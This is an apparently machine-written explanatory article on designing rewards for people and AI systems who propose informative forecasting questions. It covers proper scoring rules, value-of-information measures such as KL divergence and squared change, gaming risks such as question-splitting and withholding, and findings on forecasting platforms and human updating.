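# How to reward people and AI systems for proposing informative questions

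## Why rewards for accurate answers do not produce good questions

Organisations that want forecasts often ask a group of people for probabilities, then pay or rank them by accuracy. Researchers have studied such payments since 1950 and understand them well. Rewarding questions is a newer and less settled subject. The aim is to reward a person or AI system for proposing a question whose answer would change what other people believe about something important. Research on this draws on the theory of scoring forecasts, mechanism design (the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a wanted result), and experiments with human forecasters and language models.

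The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed programme run by the American policy research organisation RAND, shows the usual arrangement. Researchers and policymakers told the staff which issues they needed help with. The staff turned each issue into a broad question, broke that into narrower ones, and published these for a crowd to forecast. According to RAND's archive, 3,433 forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. RAND ranked the forecasters by accuracy. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes monthly stipends for forecasters with a strong record, payments for people who recruited active teams, and occasional rewards for taking part, but no reward for a good question. The accuracy rankings can distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones, but they don't measure whether the 409 questions were the right ones to ask.

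### Probabilities, updating and proper scores

Suppose a water authority wants to know whether its reservoir will run dry next summer. This is the ultimate question, U: the one it wants answered in the end. A forecaster who gives U a probability of 20% before learning anything new has a prior of 20%. Someone then proposes a candidate question, Q: was last winter's snowfall in the mountains below average? Suppose that snow falls short before 80% of dry summers and before 30% of all other summers. Bayes' rule gives the forecaster's new probability, the posterior, if the answer to Q is yes:

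P(U | low snow) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%.

If the answer is no, the same calculation gives about 7%. The forecaster expects a 40% chance of a yes and a 60% chance of a no, and the two posteriors, weighted by those chances, average to the original 20%. So a forecaster who updates correctly can't know in advance whether the answer will raise or lower the probability, but can know that it will change and roughly by how much.

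How should the authority pay for the 20%? An obvious idea is to pay in proportion to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It fails, because a forecaster who believes 20% then does best by reporting 0%. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation: under it, nobody can expect a better score from any report than from their true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The two standard examples, for an event with outcome y (1 if it happens, 0 if not), are these:

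- The Brier score is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability. A forecaster who reports 20% incurs a penalty of 0.64 if the reservoir runs dry and 0.04 if it does not.
- The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same report costs 1.61 if the reservoir runs dry and 0.22 if it does not.

For a forecaster whose true belief is 20%, the expected results of four possible reports are:

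| Report | Linear payment (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Honest forecasts score better than dishonest ones in the last two columns and worse in the first. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs, and trace the logarithmic score to Good in 1952. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, gives the example in its *Scores FAQ* of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. Under the logarithmic score, this gains 0.009 if the event happens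 and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

A line of algebra shows what the Brier score pays for. If a forecaster believes b and reports r, the expected penalty is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term measures how far the report departs from the forecaster's belief, and it is zero when the forecaster reports honestly. The second depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about the event. Neither depends on how anyone would use the answer. In the reservoir example, the snow question has a probability of 40%, so an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 on it. A football match that the home side has a 40% chance of winning carries the same expected penalty. A panel scored on both questions would see no difference in expected penalty, although the water authority cares a good deal about the snow and not at all about the match.

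Changing to another proper score doesn't help. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) considers an expert who has to predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it as often as desired today, at a fixed cost per flip. Some proper scores reward effort more strongly and so induce more flips. But the coin is given in advance, and none of these scores gives the expert a reason to point out that a different coin matters more.

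Rewarding accuracy does create one indirect motive to think of good questions. A forecaster who thinks of checking the snow records can expect a Brier penalty on U of about 0.13 instead of 0.16. But in a contest, a forecaster who puts the same question to everybody loses this advantage. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that nine of the ten top-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told them about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. The organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress had to make comments compulsory after a first round with few forecasts. Low comment rates have other possible causes, such as laziness, but the motive to withhold is clear, and it applies to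 questions at least as much as to facts.

Where forecasters choose which questions to answer, the b(1 − b) term discourages them from choosing uncertain ones. Even a perfectly informed forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on an event with a probability of 50%, compared with about 0.02 on an event with a probability of 2%. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who wants to lower an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly. Forecasts between 40% and 60% will worsen this person's average whatever happens. If panel members could also write the questions, they would improve their scores most by adding near-certainties.

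Meteorologists met the same difficulty when comparing forecasts for places with different weather. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts cover exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists usually correct for this with a "skill score", which measures improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the possible improvement. But a skill score is generally not proper, even when the score it is based on is.

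Forecasting platforms mostly subtract the crowd's score from the forecaster's own. In a discussion of an early draft by Sempere and Lawsen, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which runs several of these platforms, argued that this largely solves the selection problem because forecasters then choose questions where they think they can improve on the crowd. The argument is fair for large errors but weaker for small errors on serious matters. One example from the discussion was whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. Moving the crowd's forecast from 3% to nearly 0% could matter a great deal to people downstream, but it improves a Brier score by less than 0.002. In some experiments the organisers multiplied the payment on questions they considered important, which works but relies on their judgement of importance rather than on the score.

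### The platforms' faults, and what has changed

The Sempere and Lawsen paper is now partly history. It covers Metaculus, Good Judgment Open (a public site from which the firm Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters") and CSET-Foretell, the Georgetown University project that later became RAND's. Its most striking result concerns the last two, which averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and suppose that otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. If the event happens, the question closes and the first fortnight's forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast makes up 2/52 of it. The forecaster therefore wants to minimise

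0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

and the best report is about 74%, from someone who believes 10%. The underlying Brier score is proper; the averaging spoils it. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during a US government forecasting programme, where the other participants voted against a correction. The platform that its superforecasters use in-house has a proper score.

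Prizes for the top few places cause a similar problem, because a forecaster who needs to come first has reason to gamble. In simulated tournaments of five questions against 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of the five forecasts. Rewarding volume can also encourage copying, because a newcomer could climb the rankings by entering the crowd's median on every question.

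Metaculus has since rebuilt its system. Under rules dating from March 2024, it ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores. A Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. A skipped question counts as zero, and an easy question that everyone agrees on also earns zero, so forecasters mostly no longer have a reason to hunt for easy questions. Prize money is proportional to the square of the sum, which spreads it beyond a few winners. Questions that resolve early score zero for the rest of their scheduled life, a rule that prevents the 74% problem and was already in place in 2021. Metaculus says that copying the crowd's forecast still earns decent scores, so many tournament questions hide that forecast at first.

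Squaring a proper score makes it slightly improper, but Metaculus describes the result as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The behavior of another score lends this some support. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds took the square root of the average Brier score to get a more readable scale. They at first called the result strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. With a single question, their index pushes forecasters to report 0% or 100%, but with ten independent questions the best report is already very close to the truth.

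Of the other two platforms, RAND's programme ranked people by Brier score relative to the crowd until it shut down. Good Judgment Open still used the Brier score in 2025, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, but it is unclear whether the platform has corrected the averaging.

None of these repairs changes the list of questions. Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring* gives the designers' aims as simplicity, consistency, and a balance between rewarding the best forecasters and encouraging others to take part. Metaculus does recognise question writers, but it ranks them by how many forecasters their questions attract, and a later section reports that popular platform questions turn out to be less informative. A tournament that Metaculus ran with RAND in 2025 came a little closer to rewarding good questions. Alongside the accuracy prizes, it offered $3,000 for comments that judges found clear, substantial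 and useful to decision-makers. This prize pays for considerations rather than questions, and it depends on the judges' impressions.

### Four roles and the design problem

A scheme that pays for questions has four roles. The proposer suggests a question and earns the reward for it. The evaluators are the people, models or market traders whose beliefs determine what the question is worth. The sponsor wants the information, and runs and pays for the scheme. The resolver, a person or a system, decides what the answer turned out to be. At RAND, the forecasters would have been natural evaluators. The staff wrote the questions and had sole discretion over the answers, so one team was both proposer and resolver. This did little harm while no payment depended on a question's worth, but it becomes a conflict of interest once the proposer earns a reward.

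Sempere and Lawsen had sketched a similar arrangement among their remedies. They suggested separating the people who gather information from the people who forecast, and letting forecasters name the information that had changed their minds. The following sections examine schemes that apply this idea to questions and add a payment when forecasters change their minds.

A reward for good questions is harder to design than a forecasting contest, because the proposer may know more than the evaluators, may be able to influence them, and earns money when they change their minds. In the reservoir example, evaluators who have been given an honest account of the snow records raise their probability that the reservoir will run dry from 20% to 40% if they learn that snow was short. If the proposer instead persuades them that snow falls short before 95% of dry summers and only 5% of others, the same answer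 raises it to 83%. A payment based on how far their forecast moves would roughly triple, even though the question and the actual risk are the same. A proposer who has already seen the snow survey could also offer the question only in years when the answer will surprise the evaluators, and one who also takes part in the forecasting may prefer to withhold the best question.

Proper scores guarantee honest reports only when the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. An evaluator who shares in the proposer's reward also cares about that reward, so the guarantee does not apply. Brown (1970), in *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, warned that conflicts of interest could corrupt honest-reporting schemes in political, economic and military forecasting.

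A scheme has to be incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by doing what the sponsor intends. What this requires differs for each role.

- For evaluators, it means that stating their true probabilities, before and after the answer to Q, brings the highest expected pay. A proper score on U achieves this if U resolves and the evaluators have no other stake.
- For the resolver, it means having nothing to gain from either answer, so that applying the resolution criteria (the written rules for when and how a question counts as answered) is always the best course. A flat fee comes close, provided the resolver holds no bets and owes the proposer nothing.
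- The sponsor makes the rules but can also cheat, for instance by calling a useful question worthless once the answer is in hand. A formula and a budget fixed in advance take away most of that temptation.
- For the proposer, it means that the most useful question available is also the one with the highest expected reward, and that hiding knowledge, slanting the wording or working on the evaluators brings no extra.

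The condition on the proposer is the hardest to meet. It also assumes there is a number for how useful a question is, called its value of information. The sponsor needs that number before it can write any payment rule.

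## Measuring how informative a question is

Any measure of Q's usefulness has to compare what evaluators believe about U before and after they learn Q's answer. In the example used in this section and several later ones, evaluators give U a probability of 30%. They think Q has a 25% chance of the answer Yes, which would raise the probability of U to 60%, and a 75% chance of No, which would lower it to 20%. These figures are consistent because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

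### Entropy, KL divergence and the value of information

Entropy, which Shannon introduced in 1948, is the most common measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero at 0% and 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is also the logarithmic penalty that an honest forecaster expects, with logarithms to base 2. At 30%, the entropy of U is 0.881 bits. A No would reduce it to 0.722. A Yes would increase it to 0.971, because 60% is closer to a coin toss than 30% is.

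The value of information (VOI) of Q is the amount by which evaluators expect entropy to fall. With p for the prior, p′ for the posterior and E for the average over possible answers, weighted by their probabilities,

VOI = H(p) − E[H(p′)] = 0.881 − (0.25 × 0.971 + 0.75 × 0.722) = 0.097 bits.

A question that settled U completely would be worth 0.881 bits, and a later section rates questions as a percentage of that maximum. The calculation uses only forecasts, so a sponsor can do it before anyone knows the answer to Q.

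Once the answer is in, the sponsor may want a number for what actually happened. The fall in entropy is a poor choice. It is 0.159 bits after a No but −0.090 after a Yes, so a proposer would owe money for the answer that moved evaluators most. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior avoids this:

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

It is the extra logarithmic penalty that someone who now believes p′ would expect if they kept reporting p, and it is never negative. It is 0.277 bits after a Yes and 0.037 bits after a No, so the average is 0.25 × 0.277 + 0.75 × 0.037 = 0.097 bits, exactly the VOI. The two measures differ on each answer by a multiple of p′ − p, and these differences average to zero because the posteriors average to the prior.

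That cancellation assumes that evaluators update correctly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used it to build a statistical test of whether people follow Bayes' rule. Over many updates, people who do should show as much belief movement as uncertainty reduction. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was 518% of average uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A sponsor who paid proposers for how much these evaluators' beliefs moved would pay about five times what the information was worth.

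### How the measures rank the same questions

Psychologists and statisticians have proposed several alternatives to entropy and KL divergence. Absolute change is the distance between the prior and the posterior, and squared change is its square. The likelihood ratio is the answer's probability if U is true divided by its probability if U is false, or the inverse if that is larger. In the example, a Yes has a probability of 50% if U is true and 14% if U is false, so its ratio is 3.5. Probability gain is the increase in the chance that one's best guess about U is right. Before the answer, the best guess is that U is false, which has a 70% chance of being right. After a Yes, the best guess is that U is true, which has a 60% chance of being right.

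| Measure | After Yes | After No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction (bits) | −0.090 | 0.159 | 0.097 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.277 | 0.037 | 0.097 |
| Absolute change | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Squared change | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Probability gain | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The measures differ not only in scale but often in how they rank questions. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, reanalysed several earlier experiments and found that the measures mostly agreed, so the experiments could not show which one people follow. Nelson then used a computer search to find cases where the measures disagree as strongly as possible. One set of cases involves an imaginary planet where half the creatures are "gloms" and half are "fizos". The task is to identify a creature by asking about one of its habits. In the table, information gain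 is the VOI in bits, and the squared change is calculated from the same percentages.

| Habit | Gloms | Fizos | Likelihood ratio | Information gain | Absolute change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays harmonica | 1% | 99% | 99 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.240 |
| Drinks tea | 30% | 0.01% | 451 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.044 |
| Gurgles a lot | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Wears a hula hoop | 99% | 100% | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

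The average likelihood ratio ranks the hula hoop question first. A creature without a hula hoop is certainly a glom, which makes the average infinite even though only one encounter in 200 is with such a creature. The rest of the time the answer reveals almost nothing. Nelson found the same fault after classifying about 500 passers-by on a university campus by sex and appearance. Asking about hair length leads to a correct guess of the person's sex 93% of the time, compared with 59% for asking about a beard and 52% for asking about a skirt. Yet the beard and skirt questions both have an infinite likelihood ratio, because no woman in the sample had a beard and no man wore a skirt. The ratio can also be the same whether the probability of U is 50% or U is practically settled. It describes the strength of a piece of evidence well, but a sponsor who paid according to it would attract questions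 with a tiny chance of a conclusive answer.

The disagreement over tea and gurgling is harder to resolve by common sense. A creature that drinks tea is almost certainly a glom, but most creatures don't drink it. Learning whether a creature gurgles always shifts the probability by 20 points but never settles whether it is a glom. Absolute change favours the steady shift, while information gain and squared change favour the occasional large one.

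### How people choose questions

Nelson asked students to rank the four habits by usefulness. Of 148 usable rankings, 48 matched information gain exactly and 40 matched absolute change, which coincides with probability gain when the two kinds of creature are equally common. None matched the likelihood ratio. *Why is Toma late to school again?*, by Ruggeri, Sim and Xu, reports that even five-year-olds can pick the more informative of two questions.

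A later experiment suggests that the criterion people use depends on how they learned the odds. In *Experience matters* (2010), Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues had students classify pictures of plankton into two species, typically for 700 to 1,100 trials, until they mastered the probabilities. The students could then look at only one feature before each guess. In one condition, one feature had a probability gain of 0.072 and an information gain of 0.135 bits, while the other had a probability gain of zero and an information gain of 0.280 bits. The feature that improved their guesses was preferred by 82% of the students who learned from experience, but by only 27% of people who read the same probabilities as percentages. Many students did both tasks, and their choices in one did not predict their choices in the other.

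People also value information that they can't use. In an experiment in *Uncertainty and Denial*, participants preferred to learn the outcome of an uncertain event even when no obvious decision depended on it. So if a sponsor asks evaluators "how useful was this question?", their answers will mix curiosity with several kinds of usefulness, in proportions that vary with how the question is presented. It is safer to ask for probabilities and calculate the question's value from them.

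### Which measures correspond to a decision

The sponsor still has to choose the formula. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a way to choose. They start from a person who has to pick an action whose payoff depends on U. News changes the person's belief from p to p′, and perhaps the best action with it. The value of the news is the expected payoff of the new best action minus that of the old one, both calculated with the new belief p′. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals this value in at least one decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it has three properties:

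- News that leaves belief unchanged counts as zero.
- No news counts as less than zero.
- For any two sources of news, the expected total is the same whichever arrives first.

The third property, order-invariance, holds only on average. A measure that had the other two properties and gave the same total in both orders for every actual pair of answers would be zero everywhere.

KL divergence and squared change pass the tests. Entropy reduction fails because it can be negative. Absolute change fails the order test, as does every other metric. A metric is a measure that behaves like distance on a map, where a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct route. With a valid measure, when belief moves in a straight line, stopping along the way makes the total smaller. For example, going from 30% to 50% in one step gives a squared change of 0.04, while stopping at 40% gives 0.01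 + 0.01 = 0.02. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio fails for the same reason as other metrics, because it is a distance between log-odds.

Each valid measure of news has exactly one matching measure of uncertainty, whose expected fall always equals the expected movement. KL divergence matches entropy, and squared change matches p(1 − p). In the example, p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.18, so the expected squared change is 0.03. A sponsor who advertises questions by their VOI in bits but pays for squared change is therefore rewarding a different quantity from the one advertised.

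The match can be shown on a graph of the uncertainty measure over probabilities from 0% to 100%, with a tangent to the curve at the prior. The value of the news is the vertical gap between the tangent and the curve at the posterior. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (2024) extends the result to data pricing.

Proper scoring rules have the same structure. If someone believes an event has probability b but reports r, their expected Brier penalty is (r − b)² + b(1 − b). The first term is squared change, and the second is its matching uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) restates a result from Savage (1971) that, under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule's penalty is also a Bregman divergence from the actual outcome to the report. A sponsor can therefore measure belief change and forecasting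 accuracy on the same scale if both formulas come from the same scoring rule.

KL divergence has another advantage when U has more than two possible outcomes. According to *On the Structure of Information* (2024), it is the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence, a measure built from the ratios of new to old probabilities. Splitting "the reservoir runs dry" into "dry in July" and "dry in August" therefore leaves the payment unchanged if the answer to Q raises both probabilities in the same proportion. A payment based on squared change would fall, even though the answer is just as informative.

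### Why absolute change rewards splitting

Rewarding absolute change, which is how far evaluators' belief moved, lets a proposer earn more by asking a vaguer question first. Suppose evaluators give U a probability of 50%, and a proposer has a question that would settle it. Asking it moves belief to 0% or 100%, so the proposer earns 0.5 either way. The proposer could instead start with a vaguer question that is equally likely to move belief to 25% or 75%, which earns 0.25, and then ask the one that settles U. From 75%, belief rises to 100% with probability 75%, which earns 0.25, or falls to 0% with probability 25%, which earns 0.75. The second question therefore earns 0.375 on average, and by symmetry the same holds from 25%. The two questions together earn an average of 0.625, which is 25% more than the single question earns for the same information.

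| From a prior of 50% | One question | Vaguer question | Settling question | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Squared change | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 1 |

The extra money comes from reversals. When belief goes from 50% to 75% to 100%, absolute change pays 0.5, the same as for a direct move from 50% to 100%. When belief goes from 50% to 75% to 0%, it pays 1.0. Squared change pays 0.125 for the first path and 0.625 for the second. Weighted by the probability of each path, these payments average 0.25, the same as squared change pays for a direct move.

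The proposer can earn more by splitting the answer into smaller pieces. If each piece moved belief up or down by 5 points, evaluators would need an average of 100 steps to reach certainty, and the proposer would earn an average of 5.0, ten times the original payment. With steps of 2.5 points, the averages would rise to 400 steps and a payment of 10. Abraham Neyman proved in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012) that the largest possible total grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Rewarding squared change would pay an average of 0.25 in each of these cases.

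This is an objection to paying a running total, and it doesn't rule out using absolute change to rank single questions. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) defines information more broadly, allowing any non-negative convex function of the posterior to measure the information in an observation. Absolute change from a fixed prior qualifies. It also fits a simple decision problem, in which a sponsor who is exactly undecided between two actions at 30% should value news in proportion to how far it moves belief from 30%. But after belief moves to 60%, the sponsor would still be undecided only at 30%, while the next absolute change is measured from 60%.

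KL divergence and squared change remove the gain from splitting a question only if evaluators update correctly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Splitting turns one strong answer into several weak ones. If a weak answer should move belief from 50% to 55% but actually moves it to 60%, the squared change is 0.01 instead of 0.0025. With such evaluators, a proposer could get a larger reward by splitting a question, even under a valid measure.

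### Payments and delay

Frankel and Kamenica prove a result directly relevant to paying proposers. In their model, a buyer pays a seller for information over two periods. Each period's payment depends only on the buyer's belief before and after, is never negative, and is zero if the belief does not change. The seller wants the highest expected total payment and reveals everything by the end of the second period, but can delay in two ways. Before learning anything, the seller can choose a less informative source for the first period and leave the rest for the second, as in the splitting example. The seller can also learn something in the first period and withhold it until the second. Under these conditions, a payment rule never gives the seller a reason to delay if and only if it is a valid measure of information.

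In the running example, suppose a proposer has learned that the answer to Q is Yes, and U will become known in the next period. Under KL divergence, the proposer expects to earn the same total by revealing the answer now or by waiting. Revealing it now earns 0.277 bits immediately and an expected 0.971 bits later, when belief moves from 60% to the truth, for a total of 1.248. Waiting earns nothing now, but belief later moves straight from 30% to the truth. Because the proposer knows the real chance is 60%, they expect that move to earn 0.6 × 1.737 + 0.4 × 0.515 = 1.248 bits.

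Under absolute change the proposer expects 0.78 from revealing at once and 0.54 from waiting. This rewards promptness, which the sponsor wants, but Frankel and Kamenica show that any rule that strictly rewards promptness in one case must strictly reward delay in another. For absolute change, the other case is splitting. Within the model, the best a sponsor can do is make the proposer indifferent. If the proposer also prefers to be paid sooner, a valid measure is enough to favour revealing at once, because the total is the same and part of it arrives earlier.

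The conditions leave out several things that proposers can do. The seller in the model can postpone information but cannot withhold it permanently, and the buyer responds only to explicit, verifiable information and draws no conclusions from silence. The seller also cannot choose which questions exist. A valid measure therefore does not stop a proposer from offering a question only when its answer will surprise evaluators, as with the snow survey. In the running example, a Yes would earn 0.277 bits and a No only 0.037, so even a small submission fee could make the question not worth offering when the answer is No.

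### When only one decision matters

Validity rules out some formulas but leaves many measures, one for each way a sponsor might use the information. The simplest case is a choice between two actions. Suppose U in the running example is whether a river will flood a town. The council can put up barriers for $5 million, which would prevent $10 million of damage if the flood comes. The barriers are worth their cost if the probability of a flood is above 50%, so at 30% the council does nothing. A No doesn't change that decision, so it is worth nothing to the council. A Yes raises the probability to 60%, at which the barriers prevent an expected $6 million of damage for $5 million. The Yes is therefore worth $1 million, and since its probability is 25%, the question is worth $250,000.

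In general, with a decision threshold r, the value of an answer is |p′ − r| times the amount at stake if r lies between the prior and the posterior, and zero otherwise. If the barriers cost $6.5 million, the threshold would be 65%, and neither answer would reach it. The question would still have a VOI of 0.097 bits, but the council should pay nothing for it. Evaluators may resist this conclusion. Nelson reanalysed a study by Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) in which people rated medical tests. One of the tests that could not change the most likely diagnosis still received an average rating of 48 out of 100.

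If a sponsor has one decision to make between two actions, knows the threshold in advance, will get the answer before it has to decide, and has no other use for a better estimate of U, it should pay only for changes that cross the threshold. The payment should then grow with the distance beyond the threshold, because a flat bonus for every crossing would bring back the problem with absolute change. Suppose belief starts at 30% and the threshold is 50%. A single question that settles U has a 30% chance of moving belief across the threshold. Asking Q first raises the expected number of crossings to 0.5, because belief may cross the threshold and later return. The expected payment under the distance formula is 0.15 in both cases.

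Threshold payments can be harsh on individual proposers. Suppose the answers to two questions each double the odds of a flood. The first answer raises the probability from 30% to 46%, and its proposer earns nothing. The second raises it to 63%, and its proposer earns 0.13 times the stake. The two questions contributed equally, and reversing their order would have reversed the rewards. Frankel and Kamenica point out that their measure values each piece of news in isolation, without accounting for how much it adds to other news that may come. If a sponsor expects to need several questions before it can decide, threshold payments give nobody a reason to propose the early ones unless the proposers share the reward.

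Most sponsors have more than one decision to make, or don't yet know which decisions they will face. For a question with two outcomes, every valid measure is a weighted sum of threshold payments. Weighting all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally gives squared change, apart from a factor of two. KL divergence gives a threshold r the weight 1/(r(1 − r)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. A rise from 1% to 3% therefore earns about 16 times as much as a rise from 50% to 52% under KL divergence, while squared change rewards both equally. KL divergence is better for sponsors concerned with unlikely disasters, where a small change in probability can justify precautions.

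It is also harder to budget for, because the payment has no upper limit. An answer that takes U from 0.1% to near certainty earns about 10 bits, a hundred times the VOI of the example question. Capping the payment would make splitting profitable again, because several moderate steps could earn more in total than a single capped step. Squared change never exceeds 1, so it needs no cap.

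## Choosing what triggers the payment and how proposers share it

A formula tells the sponsor how much a change of belief is worth, but not which event should set off the payment. There are four main candidates:

- Rated value: the sponsor pays the question's VOI as evaluators estimate it before anyone knows the answer to Q.
- Belief movement: once Q has an answer, the sponsor pays the KL divergence from the evaluators' old forecast of U to their new one.
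- Entropy reduction: the sponsor pays at the same moment, but for the fall in the entropy of their forecast.
- Accuracy gain: the sponsor waits until U resolves and pays for the improvement in the evaluators' score on U. Under the logarithmic score, this is log₂(new probability of the actual outcome / old probability of it).

In the running example, evaluators give U a 30% chance. Q has a 25% chance of being answered Yes, which would move them to 60%, while a No would move them to 20%. After a Yes, the accuracy gain is log₂(0.6/0.3) = 1 bit if U happens and log₂(0.4/0.7) = −0.81 bits if it doesn't. If U follows 60% of Yes answers, the average gain is 0.277 bits, which is also the KL divergence after a Yes. After a No, the gain is −0.58 bits if U happens and 0.19 bits if it doesn't, which averages 0.037 bits if U follows 20% of No answers.

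Before anyone knows the answer, all four triggers have the same expected payment, 0.097 bits. The previous section explained why belief movement and entropy reduction are equal on average. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove that the expected improvement in a proper score equals both of these expected values, if all three come from the same scoring rule. The equality requires the evaluators' probabilities to be correct and the proposer to know nothing that the evaluators don't. The table shows the expected payment in bits when either condition fails.

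| Trigger | Shared, correct beliefs | Proposer knows the answer is Yes | Proposer knows the answer is No | Answer is Yes, but U is really still at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated value | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Belief movement | 0.097 | 0.277 | 0.037 | 0.277 |
| Entropy reduction | 0.097 | −0.090 | 0.159 | −0.090 |
| Accuracy gain | 0.097 | 0.277 | 0.037 | −0.265 |

Under entropy reduction, a proposer who knows that the answer is Yes has an incentive to withhold the question, even though the sponsor most needs to hear a Yes. A proposer who knows that the answer is No gains by submitting it, though a No only strengthens what evaluators already believed. Entropy reduction therefore attracts questions with reassuring answers, and it has no advantage over belief movement to make up for this. Belief movement and accuracy gain both attract questions with surprising answers. Rated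 value doesn't depend on what the proposer knows about the answer, so proposers have no reason to pick questions by their answers. But it overpays for a question with one dramatic answer that the proposer knows to be false.

### When evaluators draw the wrong conclusion

In the last column of the table, evaluators over-react to a Yes, moving to 60% when they should have stayed at 30%. Belief movement pays 0.277 bits for this, the same as it would for a real discovery. Accuracy gain pays 1 bit in the 30% of cases where U happens and −0.81 bits in the rest, an average of −0.265. In general, accuracy gain pays for how much closer the forecast has come to the right probability. In this example, it breaks even if the right probability after a Yes is about 45%. Below that, evaluators would have done better to ignore the answer.

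Errors of this kind are common, but they vary between groups of evaluators. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more belief movement than uncertainty reduction. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In sports betting on the Betfair exchange, Augenblick and Rabin found that the two quantities were about equal after removing rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. A sponsor that pays for belief movement should therefore choose the evaluators itself, because a proposer would pick people whose beliefs move too much. The sponsor can also run the same test on its panel without knowing the right probabilities. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly, there is a less than 5% chance that the squared changes in their forecast will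 add up to more than 2.69.

The size of the error also depends on the question. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. They began to under-react when a signal was strong enough that it should move a 50% belief to about 64%. The curve the researchers fitted to these responses gives the following payments, in bits, for a weak and a strong answer.

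| Correct move | Actual move | Correct value | Belief movement | Expected accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 50% to 56.5% | 0.0072 | 0.0121 | 0.0066 |
| 50% to 90% | 50% to 83.2% | 0.531 | 0.347 | 0.504 |

Payments based on belief movement are two-thirds too high for the weak answer and a third too low for the strong one. Payments based on accuracy gain are only 9% too low for the weak answer and 5% too low for the strong one, because evaluators who update their beliefs by the wrong amount still end up closer to the truth. Rated value may have the same bias as belief movement if evaluators judge usefulness directly. When participants in the experiment could buy up to three signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

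Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose an accuracy-based reward for explanations, which a sponsor could also use for the answers to questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p, reads an explanation and changes the forecast by Δ. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The explanation's score is the average, over all forecasts by people who read it, of

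(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)².

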